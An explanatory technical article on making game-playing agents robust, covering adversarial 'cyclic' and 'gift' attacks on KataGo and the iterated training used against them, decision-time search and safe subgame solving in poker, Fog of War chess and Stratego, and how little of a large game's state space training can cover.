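For small levels, random generation with replay is usually enough. Editing levels helps when good levels are rare but similar to one another, and a learned teacher is worthwhile when random search rarely finds them. Learnability is a good default score for games that end in success or failure, if there is enough compute for the extra games it requires. Training on some random levels weakens the minimax regret guarantee, but it keeps ordinary levels in use if the teacher gets stuck on a few hopeless ones. Sampling For Learnability performed well when half of its levels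 were random.

| Warning sign | Possible cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| High-scoring levels stay in use, but the student does not improve on them | Irreducible regret, or a student that has lost the ability to learn | Train a fresh student on those levels |
| The student already solves most stored levels | The score follows success rate | Use learnability, or measure success directly |
| The student has never solved many of the stored levels | Impossible levels, or a consistent blunder | Check solvability with a search program or another agent |
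| Levels become simpler while the student is still weak | The teacher is exploiting a quirk of the antagonist | Replace the learned teacher with random levels and replay |
| The student does well on generated levels but badly after a forced deviation | The levels never lead to that state | Add starting positions, rewards or co-players to the parameters |

If the fresh student soon overtakes the old one, the problem is in the old student's network. If it plateaus at the same return, the regret may be irreducible, and the trainer can limit how often those levels appear. Levels that a search program can solve but the student has never solved should get a fixed share of training, because learnability and Mead and colleagues' score are both zero for them.

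## Adversarial training in Go: what targeted coverage achieved

A trainer who already knows one kind of state that an agent handles badly can add examples of it directly to training, without a generator to find it. Go is the most closely studied case. Researchers found a kind of position that KataGo badly misjudged, its developers added examples to its training, and the researchers then attacked the retrained program. Training on an attack stopped that attack, but newly trained adversaries kept winning.

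### The cyclic attack

Go players take turns placing stones on the crossing points of a grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by occupying its last liberty. A group that encloses two separate spaces, called eyes, is safe because the opponent cannot fill both at once.

A cyclic group is a ring of stones around enemy stones. As *Adversarial policies in Go* describes, the adversary first builds a small group, which KataGo surrounds. KataGo's stones form a ring, which the adversary then surrounds from outside and captures. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the stones inside, which have few liberties and cannot be defended. Tseng and colleagues note that an amateur can find the right defence virtually every time. But KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99%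 for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

Rings can also confuse people at first. Wu gives an example in Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. Players usually judge an eye false, meaning it will not protect the group, if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to it. In some rings, two eyes that look false by this rule keep the group alive. Wu says people usually understand the exception soon after someone explains it, whereas a neural network needs a great many examples.

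Wang and colleagues trained the first cyclic adversary by victim-play. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo, although human amateurs beat the adversary. In those games KataGo used 4,096 visits (positions its tree search examines) per move, far more than it needs to beat the best human players. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

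The same adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, even though its search simulated their replies as if they were KataGo. A Go expert on the team learned the attack from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

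An earlier attack by the same team was much easier to stop. It tricked KataGo, playing without search, into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They found the cyclic attack by attacking this repaired program. The rule worked because the early losses all depended on passing, but banning any single kind of move would not stop the cyclic attack.

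### Starting games from cyclic positions

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of training games from hand-written positions in which the attack was already under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other kinds of ring. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that by May 2023, KataGo beat the original adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games even without search.

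Researchers then trained new adversaries against successive versions of KataGo. The table shows their results, with Tseng and colleagues' estimates of the computing power used:

| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute, as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the defence | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
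| May 2023 | Cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic, retrained again | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic, retrained again | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The share for the original attack is lower than the 14% that Wang and colleagues reported because Tseng and colleagues estimated that KataGo's training used more compute.

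The developers added positions from the gift attack and the retrained cyclic attack in February 2024. By May, the gift adversary's win rate had fallen from 91% to zero in 200 games, and the cyclic adversary's from 65% to 3%. But adapting an older cyclic adversary to the new network took 293 GPU-days (days of work by one V100 graphics processor), less than 1% of the roughly 41,500 used to train KataGo's network. The 9% in the table also includes the compute used to train the adversaries on which the new one built. The new adversary's win rate was still rising when Tseng and colleagues stopped training it, so 56% is probably not the most that such an attack could achieve.

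### The gift attack

*Beyond the Board* (2024), an account of the research by the institute FAR.AI, explains the gift attack, which involves no ring. KataGo needlessly plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two, which a human would not do. KataGo then tries to capture one stone back, but the superko rule forbids any move that repeats an earlier board position. The adversary uses the delay to rescue a large group that had seemed dead.

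KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids. But in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu says the network's predictions in these positions stay the same when he changes the superko rule. He notes that the shape is fairly common in real games, where the moves usually come in a different order and the gift does no harm. His best guess is that the network learned to treat the shape as harmless everywhere.

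This suggests a problem that a trainer could easily miss by counting how often a shape occurs in training. The network had been trained on similar positions, but in nearly all of them the right judgement was the opposite of the right one here, so more games of the same kind would have strengthened the error.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues then tried to train against a whole series of attacks. They call this iterated adversarial training. They started with the KataGo network from June 2022 and the original cyclic adversary, and repeated two steps nine times:

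1. Train KataGo on a mixture of games, 18% against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and 82% against itself, until its win rate against the adversary levels off.
2. Train the adversary against the new KataGo until it wins most games at a chosen number of visits, or until it has used up its computing budget.

KataGo learned only from its own moves in games against the adversary, but from both sides' moves in self-play. The adversary games therefore supplied about 10% of the training data for choosing moves. Data from all earlier rounds stayed in use, so KataGo could keep learning from old attacks.

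Each new KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had trained with, at 256 visits. It also beat the earlier ones. But it rarely reached 100%, even though these adversaries play poor Go. Three further attacks on the final version had these results:

| Attack on the final KataGo | Win rate at 512 visits | At 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits | Compute, as a share of KataGo's |
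|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary from the ninth round | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| New adversary, "atari" | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| New adversary, "stall" | 91% | Much lower | – | 9% |

The atari adversary is the better test of whether the defence works in general. It started from an early adversary that did not yet use rings, and it never played the eight intermediate versions of KataGo, yet it learned a cyclic attack. *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, describes how the adversary induces KataGo to form bamboo joints, which are pairs of stones with a gap between them. These are normally strong, efficient connections, but here they become part of a large ring.

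The extra training also seems to have made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go. With 4,096 visits each, the starting network beat the final one in 66% of games, a difference of about 115 Elo points. Tseng and colleagues had accepted in advance that the defence might reduce KataGo's strength. They had also switched off several of its usual sources of variety, such as handicap games and branches, to simplify the software, so the adversary games may not have caused the whole drop.

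### Replacing the network

All the programs known to be vulnerable used, or probably used, convolutional networks. Each layer in these networks combines information mainly from neighbouring points, so information about a large ring has to pass through many layers. Wu had suggested that these networks learn a local procedure for judging whether a group is safe. A procedure that follows the stones and adds up liberties could keep going round a ring and count the same liberties several times, which would explain why KataGo evaluates the ring as safe.

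Tseng and colleagues tested this with a Go program built on a vision transformer, a network that can combine information from any points on the board in a single layer. They trained it from scratch by self-play for 563 GPU-days. With 32,768 visits per move, it was about as strong as top human players, and it won two of three games against professionals.

The original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, beat the transformer in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11×11. The weakness therefore does not require convolution.

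This attack, including the training of the original adversary, took more than four times as much compute as training the transformer. The further training alone took about 410 GPU-days, nearly three quarters of the compute used to train the transformer. The experiment shows that a strong transformer can have the weakness, but not whether a transformer is easier or harder to exploit than a convolutional network with the same amount of training.

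Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), found that the type of network affects how serious the weakness is. In 24 games provided by Wang and colleagues, the probability of a successful attack was 70% against a purely convolutional network and 24% against one that alternates between convolutional and transformer layers. But these games were fixed, and Ju and colleagues did not report training a new adversary against the mixed network. Training a new adversary can change the result considerably, as it did with KataGo.

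### Why practice with some rings does not cover the others

Because changing the network did not remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. Wu likewise says that rings are very rare in KataGo's self-play games, so the network extrapolates from ordinary groups.

However, self-play can't be the whole explanation. Both of the 19×19 networks that Ju and colleagues tested learned from a million games between strong human players, not from self-play, and the convolutional one was still highly vulnerable. Human games probably contain few large rings too, so a more general explanation is that the training data lacked them.

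But adding rings to the training was not enough either, and increasing their share does not seem to solve the problem. The iterated training devoted 18% of its games to the adversary, more than 200 times the share KataGo's developers started with, yet its final network still lost to new cyclic attacks, as the developers' network did.

The missing ingredient was probably variety. In his comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu lists ways in which rings can differ:

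- The ring can be large or small, and solidly or loosely connected.
- It can have a large eye, a small one or none.
- The group inside can be alive, dead or undecided.
- The ring may or may not be racing to capture another group before losing its own last liberty.
- Each group can have a different number of liberties, and there may even be another ring inside the first.

Ten such features with just two possibilities each would give 1,024 combinations. Wu argues that KataGo learns too little about rings from the many ordinary fights between large groups in its games, and that training gives an adversary no incentive to find a second flaw once it has found one that wins. If so, nine rounds of training against one adversary at a time would cover only a few of the combinations.

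The attacks fit this account. All nine adversaries in the iterated training used rings, but the rings varied in size, position and the stones inside them. Tseng and colleagues say that these differences are subtle to a human and hardly affect how difficult the attack is to stop, but what KataGo learned from one variation did not transfer smoothly to the next.

KataGo did learn something about rings themselves. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal signals for two positions that differed by one stone, which completed a ring in one position and broke it in the other. A few signals in one layer differed strongly, and training on cyclic positions changed them in much the same way as breaking the ring did. The training seems to have affected a part of the network that distinguishes rings from other groups, but KataGo still misjudged some rings.

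### Would a larger set of attacks be enough?

Tseng and colleagues think it might be, because KataGo could learn to stop any fixed attack with little compute. In the iterated training, the attackers used 18 times as much compute as the defenders, so a faster way to find attacks would allow many more rounds with the same total compute.

The defences also appear to have reduced the number of ways to attack. The cyclic adversary that beat the December 2023 network formed nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, whereas the original adversary had varied the shape. When the developers added positions from this newer adversary to the training data, its win rate fell faster than the original adversary's had after the first defence. Wang and colleagues found that attackers needed more compute to gain each percentage point of win rate against a defended network than against an undefended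 one.

The results of the iterated training are less clear, because the defence protected KataGo mainly when it searched deeply. After about 500 GPU-days, the atari adversary was winning over 60% of games at 256 visits, sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the undefended KataGo. It then made little progress against deeper search and levelled off at a 4% win rate at 4,096 visits, whereas the original adversary had quickly learned to win at higher visit counts.

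A trainer could also generate rings without waiting for adversaries to discover them. A level generator could use the features in Wu's list as its free parameters and combine them in ways no adversary had tried. This should cover far more rings than a few hand-written positions, but it would not have covered the gift attack, because the list describes only the kind of weakness people already know about.

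Tseng and colleagues propose looking for unknown weaknesses with policy-space response oracles or with the method behind DeepNash, a program that learned the board game Stratego by approximating an equilibrium. They tested neither on this problem, and pools and leagues of opponents are also untested on it. Policy-space response oracles would still require training a new attacker every round, which was the part of the iterated training that took the most compute. Tseng and colleagues also suggest updating the defended program while an adversary is still learning to attack it, so that the adversary no longer has a fixed target.

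### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo's developers have continued to correct known weaknesses. In notes on KataGo's extra networks, posted in 2025, they warn that one strong network from outside the main run may lack some of the latest corrections, because training to correct these weaknesses was still under way. In the interview with Go Magic, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of positions it used to misjudge. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because there can always be some unusual combination of ring, eyes and liberties that the training examples don't cover.

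In August 2026, KataGo's main training run began switching its self-play to transformer networks. The developers reported in September that training was fast and healthy, but the new networks were probably weaker than they should be because of problems in training. They have not published results for these networks against newly trained adversaries. Tseng and colleagues' transformer had far less training and a different design, so its losses to adversaries do not show how the new networks would do.

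The most recent published win rates for new attacks on KataGo's main networks appear to be against the May 2024 network. KataGo also began releasing larger and stronger networks that month, but Tseng and colleagues did not attack them because that would have required more work on their software.

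## Searching at decision time instead of training on more states

An agent does not need to train on a rare position if it can work out a reply when the position arises. In the Stop/Continue game, a player 2 that looks one move ahead after Continue finds payoffs of 1 and 5 and takes 5, even if it has never faced the choice. Most games are too long to search to the end, so the search has to stop early and estimate the outcome, and those estimates usually come from training.

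### Searching from an unfamiliar position

In games without hidden information, such as chess and Go, the search starts from the actual position, regardless of whose mistakes led to it. AlphaZero-style programs still depend on their network's priors and value estimates, and both can be wrong in positions unlike those in training.

Solved chess endgames show how many of a network's errors a search can correct. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, on about 20.7 million positions from nine types of endgame with three or four pieces. They counted a move as a mistake if it threw away a win or turned a draw into a loss. Over all nine types, the mistake rates were:

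| Network | Without search | With 400 visits |
|---|---|---|
| From near the start of training | 10.0% | 0.83% |
| Strong | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

Search cut mistakes by a factor of 12 for the weak network and 67 for the strong one. The strong network without search made fewer mistakes than the weak network with search.

Competent players would never reach many of these positions, but Haque and colleagues did not count how often they appeared in Leela's training. They grouped the positions in each endgame by the number of moves to checkmate. In the queen-against-rook endgame, the strong network without search made more mistakes in groups that contained few positions. A search of 400 visits corrected every mistake where checkmate was close, leaving only mistakes in longer endings. Search can therefore make up for a lack of training if the consequences of a move show up soon enough.

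*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) hints that one-sided positions are a weak point for Leela. Without search, Leela gave up the win in 0.8% of its winning positions with a queen against a pawn. The rate rose to 1.1% when it had an extra rook, which should make winning easier. Leela may have trained on fewer of these lopsided endings, though the study did not test this.

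A chess network that never searches gave mixed results on unfamiliar boards. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, removed from the training data all positions that only pawn promotion can produce, such as a board with three white queens. The network chose the top move of the chess program Stockfish in 56% of ordinary test positions and about 30% of positions of the removed kind. Part of this drop may be harmless, because a player with three queens often has several winning moves. On puzzles with a single good move, accuracy fell from 71% to 68%.

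### When more search does not help

A search can miss a good move because the network gives it a low prior. Under AlphaZero's scoring rule with c = 1, an untried move gets a bonus of P√N after N visits, where P is its prior. If the move's value estimate starts 0.1 below the leading move's, the search first tries it after about (0.1/P)² visits, which is 100 visits if P is 0.01 and 10,000 if P is 0.001.

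Even a move with a reasonable prior can be searched too little. In a puzzle described in *Chess AI* (2021), Leela examined 60 million positions and missed a forced checkmate. The winning move had a prior of 7.4%, but its benefit appears only at the end of a long line that includes a sacrifice, and 92.5% of the search went to a different move. *Impartial Games* (2022) discusses a similar failure and notes that conventional chess programs, which search more exhaustively, would typically find such a checkmate almost at once.

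Wrong value estimates can make a short search worse than none. In one pawn endgame that Haque and colleagues examined, the network's first choice before searching was a winning move. The search switched to a drawing move that the network overvalued, and returned to the winning move only after about 2,700 visits.

*Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) compared KataGo with an exact solver on 22 composed Go endgame problems, each of which White can win by half a point. KataGo's strong network found a winning move in 58% of the problems without search and in 74% with 100 visits. As the limit rose towards 102,400 visits, the success rate first rose and then fell. In one problem KataGo had settled on a losing move after 25,600 visits, and in another its estimates did not distinguish winning moves from losing ones. More visits add little if the network misjudges the positions the search reaches,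 which is also why the cyclic attack still beat KataGo at 10 million visits per move.

### Why hidden information makes search harder

In poker, a search that starts partway through a game needs a probability for each hand the opponent might hold, as does a training game that starts partway through. These probabilities come from a model of how the opponent has played so far, and that model is least reliable after the opponent deviates from expected play.

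Many programs for such games compute a strategy for the whole game in advance, called a blueprint, and refine it during play. This refinement is called subgame solving. The subgame contains every situation consistent with what both players have publicly observed. Unlike the subgames in the definition of subgame perfection, it can start from many nodes at once.

Unsafe subgame solving assumes that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far. In *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) use a guessing game to show that the method can fail even if the blueprint is an exact equilibrium. Player 2 secretly chooses heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 for correctly guessing heads, 2 for correctly guessing tails, and nothing for a wrong guess. At equilibrium, both players choose heads two thirds of the time.

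When it is time to guess, player 1 solves the subgame assuming that player 2 chose heads with probability 2/3. Guessing heads earns 2/3 × 1 and guessing tails earns 1/3 × 2, so both are worth 2/3. The solver can therefore return any strategy, including one that always guesses heads. Player 2 can then choose tails every time, and player 1 wins nothing.

Safe subgame solving guarantees that the refined strategy is no more exploitable than the blueprint. The solver adds an imaginary choice for the opponent at the start of the subgame, which makes it a gadget game. There are two common types:

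- In a resolving gadget game, the opponent can enter the subgame or leave. If it leaves, it gets what its best response to the blueprint would have earned from its current information set.
- In a max-margin gadget game, the opponent must enter but chooses the information set where it does so. Payoffs count only the agent's improvement over the blueprint, so the agent maximises its smallest improvement.

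### A safe solution that keeps a bad move

*Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) shows that a safe solution can keep an obviously bad move. In the paper's version of matching pennies, player 2 secretly chooses heads or tails. Player 1 then either guesses, earning 1 if right and 0 if wrong, or forfeits and loses 1, which is always worse than guessing. At equilibrium, player 1 guesses each side half the time and earns 0.5 on average.

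Suppose player 1's blueprint forfeits half the time and guesses heads the other half. It earns 0 on average if player 2 chose heads and −0.5 if player 2 chose tails. In the resolving gadget game, player 2 can leave and receive the same average result as against the blueprint. If player 1's strategy earns at least as much as the blueprint in both cases, player 2 has no reason to enter, so player 1's decision becomes an off-path state. Every such strategy is part of an equilibrium of the gadget game, including the blueprint, which forfeits half the time.

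The only solution to the max-margin game here is to guess heads 75% of the time and tails 25%. This strategy earns 0.75 against heads and 0.25 against tails, an improvement of 0.75 over the blueprint in both cases. It eliminates forfeiting but is not an equilibrium strategy, because it equalises the improvements rather than the payoffs.

Kubíček and colleagues use trembles to fix the problem. The opponent must enter the subgame from each of its information sets with at least a small probability, which then shrinks towards zero. They call the resulting solution a gadget game sequential equilibrium. Forfeiting now lowers player 1's payoff, so player 1 no longer does it. The solution is easier to compute than in general perturbed games, which put a tremble on every move, because each path through this game has at most one decision with trembles.

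The relative sizes of the trembles affect which safe strategy the solver finds. Kubíček and colleagues make them proportional to how often the opponent's blueprint reaches each information set, with a minimum of 0.001. The solver then uses the same information as unsafe solving, but the opponent's option to leave keeps the result safe. In the matching-pennies game, if the trembles make heads slightly likelier than tails, player 1 always guesses heads:

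| Player 1's strategy | Payoff against heads | Payoff against tails | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, also a resolving solution | 0 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Resolving with trembles, heads likelier | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Max-margin | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Equilibrium | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The trembles remove the dominated move and halve the exploitability, but they don't produce the right mixture of heads and tails.

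### How much the trembles help

Kubíček and colleagues tested the method on five-card Goofspiel, Leduc hold'em and a small version of Liar's Dice. For each game they used 20 random blueprints and 25 from different stages of a counterfactual regret minimisation run. The trembles never increased the final strategy's exploitability and often reduced it, sometimes by more than 50%. The gains were larger with resolving gadget games. In Leduc, resolving with trembles based on the blueprint also beat max-margin, which researchers had generally considered the better method.

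Unsafe solving did well with poor blueprints but got worse relative to the other methods as the blueprints improved. Resolving with blueprint-based trembles did about as well as unsafe solving and remained safe. It needed more iterations to converge, but stopping early was no worse than leaving out the trembles.

Requiring safety can also prevent improvement. Suppose the blueprint for rock-paper-scissors always plays rock. A safe solution must do at least as well as the blueprint against every opponent move, including scissors, which rock always beats. Only a strategy that always plays rock meets this condition, so neither gadget game can improve the blueprint, with or without trembles. The trainer has to provide a better blueprint or give up this form of safety.

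The trembles also cover only the opponent's entry into the subgame, so the solution can still contain bad play after a further mistake inside it. Solving a new subgame before each of the program's moves reduces this problem, because the next mistake then comes before a new subgame starts. The experiments measured exploitability and match results in small games, so they show fewer losses but not whether the agent takes full advantage of an opponent's mistakes. Kubíček and colleagues leave tests in full-size poker to future work.

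### Fog of War chess

In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares their pieces can move to. A standard gadget game would have to include every position that the players' shared knowledge allows. Two-player hold'em has at most about 1.6 million such combinations of hands, but Fog of War chess can have 10¹⁸ such positions. Obscuro, the program introduced in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026), therefore searches only part of the subgame.

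Obscuro keeps a list of all positions that fit its observations, usually no more than a million, and samples up to a few hundred of them. It also accounts for what the opponent might believe, but leaves out positions that matter only through longer chains of reasoning about what each player knows. It then alternates between solving this partial game and adding new moves to it. Searching only part of the game makes search feasible but gives up the safety guarantee.

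Obscuro has no blueprint for the whole game, so it uses the strategy from its previous search. If the opponent makes a move that search did not account for, there may be no strategy that is safe against every position the opponent could have reached. Max-margin would then optimize for the worst of these positions, which Zhang and Sandholm consider too pessimistic, so Obscuro switches to resolving. It distributes half the weight among the opponent's information sets according to how likely each was under the previous strategy, and the other half equally. With 200 information sets, each gets at least 0.25%, however unlikely it was. Obscuro scored 53.3% over 10,000 games against a version that weighted all information sets equally.

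Obscuro won 16 of 20 games against the top-ranked human player and 97 of 100 against other players. Zhang and Sandholm did no training for Obscuro, but its value estimates come from Stockfish's neural network, which was built for ordinary chess. When they replaced the network with a simple count of pieces and visible squares, the original scored 81.9% against the simplified version, a lead of about 260 Elo points. In a separate series of matches, raising the thinking time from 1/16 of a second to 16 seconds per move added about 240 points. Using the network instead of the simple count therefore improved play roughly as much as multiplying the thinking time by 256. The simplified version still scored 55% against the previous best program, so the search was important too.

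### Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible configurations. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) trained Ataraxos by self-play and added a search that does not construct a subgame. Ataraxos played a 20-game series against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, and won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4.

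Before each move, a second network guesses the opponent's hidden pieces many times. For each guess, the program tries a candidate move and lets its main network play both sides for up to 40 further moves, then estimates the value of the resulting position. It averages these values for each candidate and shifts its policy towards the better ones, with penalties for moving far from the trained policy. Sokota and colleagues measured the contribution of each part:

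| Version | Seconds per move | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Network without search | 0.004 | 2,095 |
| Short search (200 playouts, 10 moves deep) | 0.26 | 2,169 |
| Full search (1,000 playouts, 40 moves deep) | 1.26 | 2,218 |
| Full search, hidden pieces guessed as if players moved at random | 1.07 | 2,148 |
| Full search, no penalty for leaving the trained policy | 1.26 | 1,733 |

The full search took about 300 times as long as the network alone and added 123 points, equivalent to an expected score of 67%. Most of the program's strength therefore came from training.

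Without the penalty, search made the program much weaker than the network alone. Sokota and colleagues attribute this to the search overfitting to the quirks of its own network, which plays both sides in the simulations. This matters when an opponent deviates from how Ataraxos would play, because the search still simulates that opponent as playing like Ataraxos from then on. The network that guesses the hidden pieces was also trained on games between copies of Ataraxos. To help it handle unfamiliar positions, Sokota and colleagues randomly switched off parts of it during training.

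Niemeijer played the program both with and without search in Barrage Stratego, a smaller variant with eight pieces per side. He lost 26–21 with 3 draws to the network alone, and later 31–14 with 5 draws to the version with search, though by then he knew the program's style. With only 50 games in each series, chance could explain the difference. He and the players in the main Stratego matches could try unusual moves, but nobody forced deviations systematically, and 20 or 50 games give a person far fewer attempts than a trained adversary gets.

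### Continuing to train during the game

Ataraxos changes its policy by only one step per search, which limits how much it can improve. Kubicek and colleagues instead use test-time reinforcement learning to train the network itself for many steps on games that start from the current situation. A small temporary network learns when the opponent should enter or leave the subgame, so the program can use a resolving gadget game without listing all its states. Another network generates sequences of past moves that could have led to what the agent has observed.

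They also studied unsafe solving with a penalty that keeps the policy close to a fixed blueprint. If this method solves the whole game, the exploitability of the result is at most

ε + R√(4ε/η),

where ε is the blueprint's exploitability, R is the largest payoff and η is the strength of the penalty. With ε = 0.01, R = 1 and η = 1, the limit is 0.21. This is a loose guarantee, and it does not cover a strategy assembled from separately solved subgames.

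All the methods improved weak blueprints in small versions of Goofspiel, Leduc and Battleship. Resolving slightly increased the exploitability of the strongest blueprints in Goofspiel and Leduc, probably because of errors in the learned values, noisy samples and too little training time.

The test on a larger version of Battleship is the most direct comparison between preparing in advance and working out a move during play. Before each move, both players received the same amount of extra computing time. One used it to train from the current situation, and the other used it to continue training from the start of the game. The first won over 80% of games. The single-step method from Ataraxos gained little in this game.

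The changes to the network's weights helped only in the situation they were made for. When the researchers kept them for later games, play got worse in other situations, because all situations share the same weights. They therefore reset the network after every game, so the agent has to work out its reply again each time the same deviation occurs.

### Choosing between training and search

| | Training on more states | Searching at decision time |
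|---|---|---|
| Cost | Mostly before play; choosing a move is then cheap | Recurs with every move |
| Simulator | Needed during training | Also needed during play, along with likely hidden states in games with hidden information |
| States it can help with | Those in training and similar ones | Any that arise, if the learned values or a short look ahead can judge them |
| Typical failure | A variation that was missing from training | A wrong value, a good move with a low prior, or a wrong model of the opponent |

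An agent that has to act within milliseconds, or has no accurate simulator of its surroundings, must rely mainly on training. A cooperative agent can easily simulate a kitchen, but it also needs a model of what its partner will do next. For a board game with a few seconds per move, search is usually worth the computation.

A program could also save time by searching longer only after a surprise, such as an opponent's move with a very low probability under its policy. If one move in 100 is surprising and gets 100 times the usual search, the average amount of search per move only about doubles. This would not help in positions like KataGo's rings, where a longer search relies on the same wrong values.

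Training on unusual states makes search more effective. In the earlier calculation, raising a good move's prior from 0.001 to 0.01 reduced the visits needed to find it from 10,000 to 100. More accurate value estimates also let the search stop sooner. Long searches can also show which positions the network needs to practice. A trainer can record where the search rejects the network's first choice and start training games there. Those games should continue to the end so that actual results correct the search's estimates, which can also be wrong.

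A network that always trains with search may come to depend on it. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) found that AlphaZero played tic-tac-toe perfectly with search, but considerably worse when it chose moves from its policy alone. If an agent will be deployed with less search than it had in training, or none, the trainer should run the forced-deviation tests under those conditions.

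## How much of a large game training can cover

A large game has far more states than any program can visit, whichever method the trainer uses to choose them.

### Positions, strategies and the training budget

Tic-tac-toe has 5,478 legal positions, or 765 if rotations and reflections count as the same, so a program can practise all of them. In Go, each of the 361 points can be empty, black or white, which allows 3³⁶¹ or about 1.74 × 10¹⁷² arrangements. According to MathWorld, John Tromp determined the exact number of legal positions in January 2016. The forum post *AlphaGo and the Standard Mistake in Research and Journalism* (2016) puts his total at about 2.08 × 10¹⁷⁰, or 1.2% of all arrangements.

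Stratego has about 10¹¹⁵ positions. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, the paper on DeepNash by Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), gives the size of the game tree as 10⁵³⁵. This figure is much larger because the tree includes a position once for every sequence of moves that leads to it.

Strategies are far more numerous than positions. A pure strategy fixes one action at every information set, so a player with A actions at each of I information sets has

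number of pure strategies = Aᴵ.

In Kuhn poker, a player has two actions at each of six information sets, which gives 2⁶ = 64 pure strategies. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that tic-tac-toe has more than 10⁵⁶⁷ strategies that behave differently. In Go, even two options at each legal position would give a number of strategies with about 6 × 10¹⁶⁹ digits.

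KataGo's main run has collected about 4.58 billion rows of training data from nearly 93 million games since November 2020. If every row held a different position, the run would have covered one in every 4.5 × 10¹⁶⁰ legal Go positions. Even a billion computers, each examining a billion positions per second for 14 billion years, would cover only about 4.4 × 10³⁵ positions, or one in 5 × 10¹³⁴ for Go and one in 2 × 10⁷⁹ for Stratego.

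Most of these positions are jumbles that no player would produce, but even without them, too many remain for training to cover. If each turn has 250 legal moves, a single 200-move game has about 2 × 10¹³ variants with exactly three changed moves, over 4,000 times the number of rows in KataGo's data. Even for 7×7 Go, KataGo's developers describe their opening books as "astronomically far from being exhaustive".

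### Generalising from a sample

Training therefore has to rely on generalisation, which works very well in Stratego. Ataraxos played 163 million games in training, so it saw at most 326 million starting set-ups, fewer than one in 10²⁴ of those available. Yet at the 2025 Stratego World Championship it won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees with a range of playing styles. Sokota and colleagues point out that DeepNash, the weaker program, had trained on about 30 times as many games. The number of states an agent has visited is therefore a poor guide to how well it will play in new ones.

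Generalisation works best when the right move depends on only a few features at a time. Ten yes-or-no features, like those in Wu's list of ways in which rings differ, have 1,024 combinations but only 180 pairs of values. If an agent can judge the features two at a time, a handful of well-chosen positions can cover every pair, but if all ten interact, it may need an example of every combination. KataGo's failure to generalise from some rings to others suggests that either the right move depends on many features at once or its network never found the simpler rule.

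The sample also has to include positions that look alike but call for different moves, or the network can ignore the feature that separates them. The games must continue with good play after the deviation, or the network will learn the wrong value for the position.

Some positions require more precision than general knowledge from ordinary games provides, so a program needs to practice them specifically. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* gives this as the reason earlier programs failed on problem 120 of the Igo Hatsuyoron.

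### Why cycles are widest at middling skill

A pool of opponents is a sample of a game's strategies, so how large it must be depends on how those strategies do against one another. Czarnecki and colleagues represent a game's strategies as a shape whose height is skill and whose width at each height is the number of strategies that beat one another in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. They argue that for most games people play for enjoyment, this shape resembles a spinning top. Few strategies beat almost all others, and few lose to almost all others, but a great many are of middling skill, each with its own strengths and weaknesses.

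They prove that very long cycles exist by constructing contrived players. In Go, each player begins by filling its own half of the board. The order in which it fills 180 points can carry about 1,000 bits of information, enough to identify it as one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ players. Once both players know whom they face, they look up the result in a fixed table, and the designated loser resigns. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle through all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ players. The same construction gives only 47 players in tic-tac-toe, because they soon run out of moves that leave the result open.

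These players can't be very strong, because they waste their opening moves and sometimes lose on purpose, but they also have to win, so they can't be the weakest. The long cycles are therefore somewhere in the middle, but the proof does not establish the shape of the whole top.

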